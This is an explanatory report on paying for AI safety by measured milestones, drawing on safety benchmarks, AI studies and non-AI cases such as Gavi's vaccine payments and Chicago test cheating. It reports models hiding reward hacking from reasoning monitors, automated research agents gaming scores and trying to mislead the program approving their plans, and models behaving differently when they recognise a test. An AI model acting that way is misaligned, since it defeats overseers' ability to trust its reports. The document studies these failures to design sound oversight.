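Safety is harder to pay for than usage, because a funder can count a product's users, but safety requires that certain things not happen. For example, a model should never delete a customer's files to finish a task sooner or help someone make a weapon. A test can only show that the failures it looks for did not happen in the situations the testers tried.

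Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test conversations without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 conversations cleanly. If people then hold a million conversations a day with it, it will fail 3,000 times a day. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the general rule is

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of tests without a failure

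Showing that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes about three million test conversations without a failure, and those conversations have to resemble real ones. Ordinary tests will almost never reveal a failure that only an unusual input triggers. TrojAI's testers could score the detection of such failures because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

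Even when failures are common enough to count, a safety score may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the safety benchmarks then in wide use for this problem. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they weighted the twelve benchmarks so that the weighted sum varied as much as possible between models. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1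 that one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
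| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table looked much like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A team with a milestone on one of these could probably reach it by switching to a larger model. Ren and colleagues also named grant applications as a cause of safetywashing, because a funder that wants safety work gives researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

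A safety property can be worth improving even if its benchmark score correlates highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is a better model, for example, but the improvement would probably have come without the grant. Targeted funding can make more difference where general progress does not help or makes things worse, as with sycophancy. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, however, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

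The choice of formula can also decide whether a score measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, and lower is better. For yes-or-no questions it works out as follows:

| Model | Confidence it states | Brier score |
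|---|---|---|
| Right 60 percent of the time | 60 percent | 0.24 |
| Right 90 percent of the time | 100 percent | 0.10 |

The first model's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly and the second model is overconfident, yet the second has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but 0.20 with a measure based only on the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

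These correlations describe the models of 2024 and can change. Ren and colleagues thought some older tests of misleading text might once have measured something distinct from capability but stopped doing so as models improved. They wanted every new safety benchmark to be published with its capability correlation. Another protection is to compare the same model before and after the safety work. Ren and colleagues distrusted this as a research custom because other researchers soon ignore it, but a contract can require it.

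### Fewer guesses or fewer answers

Later tests separate knowledge from honesty about its limits more clearly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual questions on which a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, the firm whose index South Korea used, reports the share of questions answered correctly and also what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

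OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 26 percent. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis's rates for leading models still ranged from 4 to 59 percent.

A funder who wants more reliable models might offer to pay when a team lowers this rate from 59 to 10 percent. The table shows three ways to do that on a test of 1,000 questions, starting from a hypothetical model that answers 400 correctly.

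| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 354 | 246 | 59% | 47% |
| Declines most of the questions it would get wrong | 400 | 60 | 540 | 10% | 13% |
| Withholds three quarters of its answers at random | 100 | 89 | 811 | 10% | 47% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | – |

The funder wants the first of the three new versions. The second earns the same payment, but it answers much less often, and its answers are as likely to mislead users as before. The third beats the target but is useless. These results don't require cheating or bad intentions. A team that trains a model to be cautious and tracks only the hallucination rate may end up somewhere between the first and second versions without noticing.

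The contract should therefore also require a minimum number of correct answers. If the minimum is 400, in addition to a rate of 10 percent, only the first version passes. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones is a less reliable remedy. GPT-5, with 39 right and 49 wrong out of 100 questions, would have scored about −10, which is lower than the zero for a model that declined every question.

A model can guess less without being less capable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the Google model matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' broad capability index, and attributes the Google model's gains partly to less hallucination.

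### A penalty on written reasoning

In the guessing example, the funder can at least see the declined answers. In October 2026 Google described a case in which a safety measure improved while the underlying behaviour became harder to see. The case involved reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

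Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of such shortcuts. In one small training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect this written reasoning. The run was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
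|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A milestone that paid for less talk of shortcuts would have rewarded the 61 percent drop as a success, even though the model took shortcuts somewhat more often and mentioned them less. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The funder would also have damaged the evidence that monitors use to catch the remaining shortcuts.

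In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. But both runs were small, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that penalties from an imperfect monitor can favour violations that the monitor misses.

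This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but the pressure came from training, not from anyone on Google's side gaming the measure. A funder therefore has to ask how a team lowered its safety score as well as by how much, and should not pay for improvement on a measure that the team also used as a training signal.

### Ten failures and a hidden test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests that safety scores can also lead to real improvements. In the study, AI agents worked to reduce ten bad behaviours in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests. No payment depended on the results, but the design deals with many of the problems that a funder paying by score would face.

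Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. It knew the names of the three to five benchmarks behind the score but never saw their test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

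gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 percent has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, as with TrojAI's repair score.

They then checked whether the gains were real:

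| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A further benchmark that the agents did not know about | Tuning to the named benchmarks | The top method beat the original model on all ten behaviours |
| Conversations in which another AI model invents new scenarios | Tuning to the format of a benchmark | Better on almost every behaviour |
| The same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Methods that suit only one model | The gains held |
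| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Safety at the cost of ability | No drop large enough to fail a method |

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The agents did less well on some other behaviours. In separate runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

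The most useful result for anyone writing a milestone may be that when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A contract that pays for one safety score would create the same situation.

The methods passed the check on ability even though scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test had only 200 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be statistically significant. A rule that forbids only a "significant" loss allows larger losses when the test is smaller. A funder would need about 2,000 questions to measure a change to within 3 points either way.

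The agents also tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, 26 of which repeated an earlier method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "the rational move" in its notes. Ten copied the format of a benchmark in their training data and eight tried to mislead the program that approved their plans, with some methods in more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and none is among the reported results. A funder who allows unlimited attempts would encourage human teams to rerun methods in the same way, and the rules would permit it.

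An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours cost under $1,000, excluding the processors used for training. If teams can reach a safety target that cheaply, a large payment for reaching it makes little sense. The funder would do better to spend the money on finding failures that nobody can yet measure and building tests for them.

Such tests would have to cover what this study left out. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the original model scored between 5 and 90 percent, so it failed at least a tenth of the cases. They name unknown and rare failures as a problem for their approach, because the agents then have no score to raise. A commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* objects more broadly that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. If that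 is right, paying for higher scores draws researchers away from the work that safety needs most. The August study does not answer this objection, since its agents mostly combined and refined published methods.

### When a model recognises a test

A safety test also loses value if the model can tell it from ordinary use. The model may then behave well during the test and differently afterwards, without anyone at the company planning it. OpenAI has published examples of a model's written reasoning about whether hidden tests will check its work. The problem is more serious for safety than for capability, because recognising a test can lead a model to refrain from lying but does not enable it to solve a hard mathematics problem.

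*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a new report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if the models behave the same way outside tests, but a lower rate alone cannot show that they do, because training can make a model better at spotting tests as well as improve its behaviour. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test. A funder could set the same condition and hold back part of the payment until records from real use confirm the score.

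### Experts as the alternative

Since safety scores have these weaknesses, most funders of safety research rely on experts to choose among proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much such experts agree. They had an AI model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers individually scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the two pairs' preferences.

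| Which preferences they compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researchers felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, for proposals at least two points apart (the 92 pairs in the benchmark) | 77% |

A coin toss would agree half the time, so the first figure is very low. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and discussion can fix those with little effort. The 77 percent figure applies only to pairs where the researchers saw a clear difference, and it rises to 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

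Several reviewers are better than one only if each is right more than half the time. If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 77 percent of the time, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time. If each is right 53 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 54 percent of the time. A funder can therefore trust a small panel to reject a clearly worse proposal, but the panel's choice between two similar proposals is little better than chance.

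TASTE measures agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research, so the experts could all be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Real grant reviewers often know the applicants' earlier work, and judging finished research at a milestone may be easier than predicting which plan will succeed.

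AI models cannot yet replace the experts. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice on 60 percent of the pairs. Almost all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

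## Vaccination payments and school tests: how far rewarded figures were inflated

AI funders rarely have an independent figure to compare with the score they pay for, so they cannot tell how much the payment has inflated that score. Researchers have made this comparison for a fund that paid governments for each extra vaccinated child, and for Chicago schools that could lose their staff over low test scores.

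### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, began paying governments by results in the early 2000s. A country first received money based on the number of children it expected to vaccinate. Later it earned $20 for each child who had all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, beyond the number in its first-year target. Governments supplied the counts from their own records, and outside auditors checked each country's reporting system once. Gavi has said that its board chose official figures because they arrive quickly and because it wanted to strengthen national record-keeping instead of building a parallel system.

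*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, which ask mothers or other carers about their children's vaccinations. The study covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and used a statistical model to estimate the trend between surveys. It then tested whether the gap between official and survey figures was linked to Gavi's payments, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time.

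In the countries Gavi paid, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but surveys supported only 7.4 million. Gavi paid $290 million and should have paid about $150 million based on the surveys. It spent about $39 per additional child counted in the surveys, almost twice the intended price. Of the 51 countries in the scheme, 39 overstated their increase, six of them about fourfold and another ten more than twofold, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). Eight understated it and so lost money, which suggests that poor records caused some of the errors.

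Lim said nobody knew exactly why the figures differed, but that the gaps began to widen when Gavi started paying. Clinics may have kept poor records, or health workers may have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) adds that workers may tick the box without giving the injection or vaccinate the same child twice during a campaign, and that officials may adjust the totals. Mothers also forget vaccinations, so the true figure is probably between those given by the two sources.

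Forgetting alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Gavi paid for increases. If mothers always forget one vaccination in ten, surveys understate the increase by only a tenth. To reduce an increase of 13.9 million to 7.4 million, mothers would have had to forget almost half of all vaccinations. But much of the gap between official and survey figures existed before the payments. Worldwide, official coverage was already 12 percentage points above the survey estimate when Gavi began, and the gap grew to about 16 points by 2006.

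### Gavi's reply and its new rules

Gavi suspended the payments but disputed the size of the error. Gavi's *Immunisation services support ISS update* compared the official figures with estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations children's fund, UNICEF. On that basis, Gavi had possibly overpaid eight countries by $30 million to $40 million and underpaid three others by about $1.5 million. Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had counted start-up grants as rewards, included two countries that never received a reward, and relied on a model where survey data were missing. It also said that nobody had found any misuse of the money.

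Gavi's estimate has a weakness too, because WHO and UNICEF use governments' own reports as one of their sources and may repeat some of the exaggeration. If the true figure lies between the two estimates, Gavi overpaid by a tenth to a half of the $290 million.

In March 2009 Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries. Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS* says a team of outside experts had advised it to base rewards on WHO and UNICEF estimates, and partly on the proportion of children vaccinated. In a growing population, the number of vaccinated children can rise while the proportion stays the same. The researchers behind the study said their key finding remained unaddressed, according to Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009).

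Gavi then built a stricter scheme into the health system grants it approved from 2012. *Review of Gavi's Performance-Based Funding (PBF) Component of its Health System Strengthening* (Schäferhoff, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. A country that started below 90 percent coverage earned $30 for each additional child vaccinated, but only if its official coverage was no more than five points above the WHO and UNICEF estimate. A country that started at 90 percent or more had to pass the same check but earned a bonus just for staying at that level.

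| Coverage at the start | Countries assessed, 2014–2017 | Countries that earned a payment | Share of the $34.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent or more | 12 | 11 | 87.5% |
| Below 90 percent | 19 | 5 | 12.5% |

The check made exaggeration less profitable, but most of the money went to countries that already had high coverage. In 2017, poor data was the only reason for half of the failures to qualify. A country with weak records could vaccinate more children and still earn nothing. Allowing a difference of ten points instead of five would have helped very few countries.

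Independent measurement would have avoided much of this, but the donors in a similar health scheme in Central America spent 14 percent of their money on it. The same share of Gavi's original $290 million would have been about $41 million. That is far less than the overpayment Lim and colleagues estimated but slightly more than Gavi's own estimate, so the checking would have paid for itself by the first estimate but not by the second.

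In December 2019 Gavi's board approved ending the rewards. According to the paper the board considered (Gavi 2019), a single scheme for all countries had not provided effective incentives suited to each one. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to estimate that Gavi's support raised coverage with this type of vaccine by 8.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 14). That estimate covers all of Gavi's support, including supplying vaccines, so it doesn't show what the rewards achieved.

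### Chicago's answer sheets

In 1996 Chicago began to judge schools by test results, the practice Campbell had warned about. It put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school that did not improve could lose all its staff. The city also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. The tests were multiple-choice, and school staff afterwards erased stray marks on the answer sheets and darkened faint ones.

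Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in more than 40,000 sets of classroom results from 1993 to 2000. They looked for two signs. One was a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the same pupils took the next test:

jump = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

The ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain in the city to 1 for the largest. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71, while a class in the middle both years gets 0.50.

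The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of questions on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt calculated how likely each block of identical answers was to arise by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and other test scores. They also looked for classes whose answers were unusually alike, either overall or only on certain questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

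Either sign can have an innocent cause. A good teacher produces large gains, and a class that has spent months on fractions will answer those questions alike. In most classrooms the two signs were only weakly correlated, but among the classes with the strangest answers, the rate of suspicious score jumps rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the normal rate as cheating and estimated that it occurred in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

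They consider this a minimum. When they altered real answer sheets, changing six answers for each of half the students in a class, their method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of classes in which they simulated the same gain from good teaching.

In 2002 the city let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. They had sorted most of the classes in advance. The table shows reading gains since the previous spring. The citywide average gain was 14.3 points.

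| Type of class | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Probable cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains with normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gains, while classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. A funder who saw only the ordinary test results would have given the largest rewards to the teachers who had probably cheated.

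### Cheating near the pass mark

Cheating increased after 1996, but only where the new rules threatened staff or pupils. On any one test, the strictest version of the method flagged 1.1 percent of classes. The probation rule and the rule on holding pupils back each raised the rate by roughly half a percentage point in classes well below average. The rate did not change significantly in classes well above average. The threat alone was enough to increase cheating, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years and teachers' pay did not depend on the scores.

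Teachers cheated most for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before. These pupils were just below the norm used to decide probation, so changing a few of their answers could lift them above it. GALE's translation teams had a similar reason to work on documents just below the threshold, though they could improve those documents honestly.

Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own class were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Teachers whose classes combined several year groups were 65 percent less likely to, probably because they would have needed two answer keys. Jacob and Levitt thought ordinary test security could prevent much of this cheating at low cost.

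Cheating explained only a small part of the rise in Chicago's scores. According to The Chicago Reporter, an early version of the study attributed at most 10 percent of the city's gains to cheating, though that version estimated less cheating than the later one. The rest could have come from better teaching or from drilling pupils for the test. The method cannot separate these two because drilling, which breaks no rule, leaves no strange answers.

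### Rwandan clinics

A trial in Rwanda shows that payment by results can improve the real outcome. Basinga and colleagues studied 166 health facilities, half of which were randomly chosen to start receiving payment by results in 2006. The others kept their traditional funding for almost two years, as *Drivers of improved health sector performance in Rwanda* describes. Basinga and colleagues raised this comparison group's budgets by the average amount the first group earned, so the effect came from the incentive, not extra money.

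The government paid a fee for each of 14 services, such as $4.59 for a birth at the facility, according to *The effect of performance-based financing on illness, care-seeking and treatment among children*. It reduced the fees if a facility scored badly on quality (*Performance-based Incentives to Improve Health Status of Mothers and Newborns*). Basinga and colleagues measured the results with their own surveys of facilities and households, so they did not have to rely on the reports used to calculate the payments.

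*How can human resources for health interventions contribute to sexual, reproductive, maternal*, a review of such studies, lists the effects:

| Outcome | Effect of payment by results | Chance of a difference this large if the payment had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Births at a health facility | Up 23% | 1.7% |
| Quality of prenatal care | Up 0.157 standard deviations | 2% |
| Tetanus vaccination during prenatal care | Up 7.2% | 5.7% |
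| Women making at least four prenatal visits | No improvement | 82.5% |

The effects were larger where the fee was high and staff controlled the result (*Structural, institutional and organizational factors associated with successful pay for performance programmes*). A nurse can examine a patient more carefully, but finding pregnant women and persuading them to return four times takes much more work, and the fee for that was small.

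Payment by results does not always work, even for similar services. *Comparative effectiveness of financing models in development assistance for health* reports that one such scheme in the Democratic Republic of Congo did not improve full vaccination of children.

### What applies to AI contracts

Gavi's experience is a warning against paying for results that developers report themselves. The figures can be badly wrong even if nobody plans to deceive, because each person who records a result has some reason to resolve doubts in the same direction. An engineer who reruns failed tests but accepts successful ones biases the results in a similar way. The auditors checked only once, so they could not show whether reporting got worse after payments began.

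Chicago's retest supports keeping a second measure that nobody is paid for, as TrojAI did with its holdout set. An AI funder can retest more easily than a school system because a saved model does not change between tests. But the retest needs new questions, because a model that has memorised the answers will repeat them each time. Pupils whose teacher corrected their answer sheets would do badly on any honest test, even one that reused the same questions.

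Jacob and Levitt's statistical method would be harder to copy. They used thousands of classrooms to establish what results were normal, and a funder with five teams has too few for that. The funder can still look for their last sign of cheating, success on hard questions combined with failure on easy ones. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

The size of the inflation in these cases can't be applied to AI benchmarks. Gavi relied on records from thousands of clinics, and Chicago's teachers handled the answer sheets. An outside tester who runs a sealed test removes both opportunities to alter results, but developers can still tune a system to the test.

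Rwanda's success is also hard to repeat in research. Its clinics already knew how to deliver a baby, and the government was paying for exactly what it wanted more of. Some AI work is similar, such as labelling data or checking software for known faults, and a fee for each verified task could suit it well. But a team trying to invent a reliable way to detect deception in a model may not know how to reach the target, however much it is paid.

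## How to write a milestone that resists gaming

The main cases differ in who produced the figure that decided the payment and in how easily someone could influence it.

| Case | What the funder paid | Who ran the test | Sealed? | Pass mark | What went wrong | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALE (DARPA) | The next year's contract | The teams; official editors scored | No | Accuracy, later accuracy on most documents | Chinese targets were too high | Human editing exposed tuning that hurt translations |
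| Netflix Prize | $1 million | Netflix | Yes | Error 10% lower | Netflix did not use the winning blend | The gains held on the deciding half |
| ARC Prize | $600,000 to $700,000 | The organisers | Yes | 85% of puzzles | About 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles | A separate set for the final ranking, from 2025 |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | A harder stage, and a better case for renewal | NIST | Yes | Loss below 0.3465 | Many detectors worked in one round only | No clear tuning to the sealed models |
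| South Korea | Computing power | A private firm, a state agency, experts and users | Unclear | Rank on a composite score | Nobody could check the experts' marks | The index alone could not decide the result |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $35 billion | OpenAI would have reported its own success | Unknown | A secret event or a stock market listing | Outsiders cannot tell what counted | Untested, because Amazon paid anyway |
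| Gavi | $20 per extra vaccinated child | Governments | No | None; a fee per child | Reported gains were almost twice what surveys found | A later check against outside estimates |
| Chicago schools | Schools kept their staff | School staff | No | 15% of pupils at the national norm | Cheating in at least 4 to 5% of classes a year | A retest exposed the false gains |
| Rwandan clinics | A fee for each service | Clinics; researchers ran separate surveys | No | None; a fee per service | No more repeat prenatal visits | Births at clinics rose 23% |

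Inflation was worst where the people who wanted the money also supplied the figure, as governments did for Gavi and teachers did in Chicago. But GALE's translation teams held the test material themselves, and nobody reported cheating. Rwanda's clinics also reported their own work, and independent surveys confirmed that more women gave birth in the clinics.

Where an outsider ran a sealed test, the scores were mostly sound, but the funder did not always get what it wanted. Netflix, for example, never used the blend of models that won its prize. A sealed test makes results hard to fake, but a funder can still choose the wrong thing to measure.

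Some targets also proved too hard, as happened with Chinese in GALE and with every company in South Korea. DARPA and the Korean ministry could carry on because they had not promised to follow the pass mark strictly. That freedom made their decisions harder for the teams to predict and, in Motif's case, harder to accept.

### Strong pay draws effort from work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why tying a bonus to a good measure can leave an employer worse off. It considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' scores in basic skills but should also encourage curiosity and clear writing. The teacher's time is limited, so drilling for the test leaves less for everything else.

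If the teacher does not mind risk, or luck does not affect the scores, the best bonus is

best pay per hour of measured work = M − d × U

M is the value to the employer of one more hour of measured work, and U is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work. The number d is how much unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra hour of measured work.

Suppose an AI funder values an hour spent raising a benchmark score at $100, and an hour spent making the system reliable in ways the benchmark doesn't measure at $150. If each extra hour on the score takes half an hour away from the reliability work, the best rate to pay for work on the score is 100 − 0.5 × 150, or $25 an hour. If it takes away three quarters of an hour, the rate falls to −$12.50. A negative rate would lead the team to lower its score on purpose, so the funder should pay nothing for the score, even though a higher score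 is worth having and the test measures it perfectly.

When luck affects the score and the team dislikes risk, a positive rate should be lower still. But d can be negative if fixing the faults that a benchmark reveals makes the rest of the system easier to improve. The funder should then pay more than the score's direct value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, in the extreme case where the unmeasured work is indispensable and competes with the measured work for the worker's attention. The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus, which is true of most researchers. Their evidence from real firms is indirect. For example, where individual sales were hard to measure, electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents on commission.

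The same model suggests putting easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak incentives. An AI funder could pay one team for each verified software repair and give another a fixed grant to study why the faults occur. If one team did both for a single bonus, it would probably make many repairs and learn little about what causes the faults.

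### What repeated submissions give away

A test can lose its value even if the questions stay secret, because every score reveals a little about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a team submits many sets of random guesses and keeps the sets that scored above half. It then answers each question with the majority vote of those sets. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

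On a benchmark with 4,000 questions, a team can reach a score of about 57 percent by making 400 random submissions. It would still get 50 percent on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score. The random guesses in the attack rarely clear the margin, so the team learns almost nothing about which of them were slightly better. If k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, the possible errors grow as follows:

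usual leaderboard: in proportion to √(k / n)

Ladder: at most in proportion to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions on a 4,000-question test multiplies the possible error of the usual leaderboard by ten, but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about an eighth. That limit is loose for a test of this size, but in a simulated attack the Ladder's scores stayed about as close to the truth as chance allowed, while the usual leaderboard's scores became badly inflated.

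Blum and Hardt also developed a version that sets the margin automatically. When they tried it on 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the ranking hardly changed. Entrants had overfitted very little, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in a real one. One drawback is that an honest team that makes a small but real improvement sees no change in its score.

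The Ladder is also weaker if one team can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Netflix Prize had this loophole, because its original rules (Netflix, 2006) limited each team to one submission a week, later relaxed to one a day, but let a person join several teams. In 2007, BellKor was in first place and KorBell was in second. According to a blog post, *Netflix* (2007), the second name was presumably a way around the limit. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which works however many accounts a team has.

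### How much luck gets past a pass mark

Even without leaks, a system can pass because it happened to get easy questions. Suppose a funder pays for a score of 70 percent on 500 fresh tasks, and a team's system would solve 68 percent of all such tasks in the long run. It needs 350 correct answers and should expect 340. The typical error is

√(500 × 0.68 × 0.32) ≈ 10.4 answers

so it needs to be about one typical error above its average. The chance of that is about 18 percent. If the team can try ten times, each time on new tasks, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 percent.

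| True success rate | Passes one test of 500 tasks | Passes at least one of ten such tests | Passes one test of 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 3% | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| 68% | 18% | 86% | 3% |
| 70% | 52% | Over 99% | 51% |
| 72% | 85% | Over 99% | 98% |

Good teams can also fail by chance, since a system with a true rate of 72 percent fails a single 500-task test about 15 percent of the time. The funder could raise the pass mark to 71.6 percent, which would cut the 68 percent system's chance of passing to 5 percent, but the 72 percent system would then pass only 60 percent of the time. More tasks would reduce both kinds of mistake, although no test can reliably separate a system at 69.9 percent from one at 70.1.

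The funder should therefore decide whether wrongly paying a million dollars would be worse than losing a good team. If it would, the funder can set the pass mark a few points above the level it needs. If not, it can set the mark slightly lower and ask for a second test of any system that passes narrowly. In both cases, the contract should fix the number of tries.

### Who runs the test, and on which tasks

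Using an independent tester is the best-supported design choice, since the governments Gavi funded and the teachers in Chicago could alter their own results. The funder should choose and pay the tester, because a company that sells services to developers has a reason to keep them happy. The Central American health scheme spent 14 percent of its money on measurement, and the same share of a million-dollar grant would be $140,000. Independent testing also requires the team to make its software run unattended on someone else's computer.

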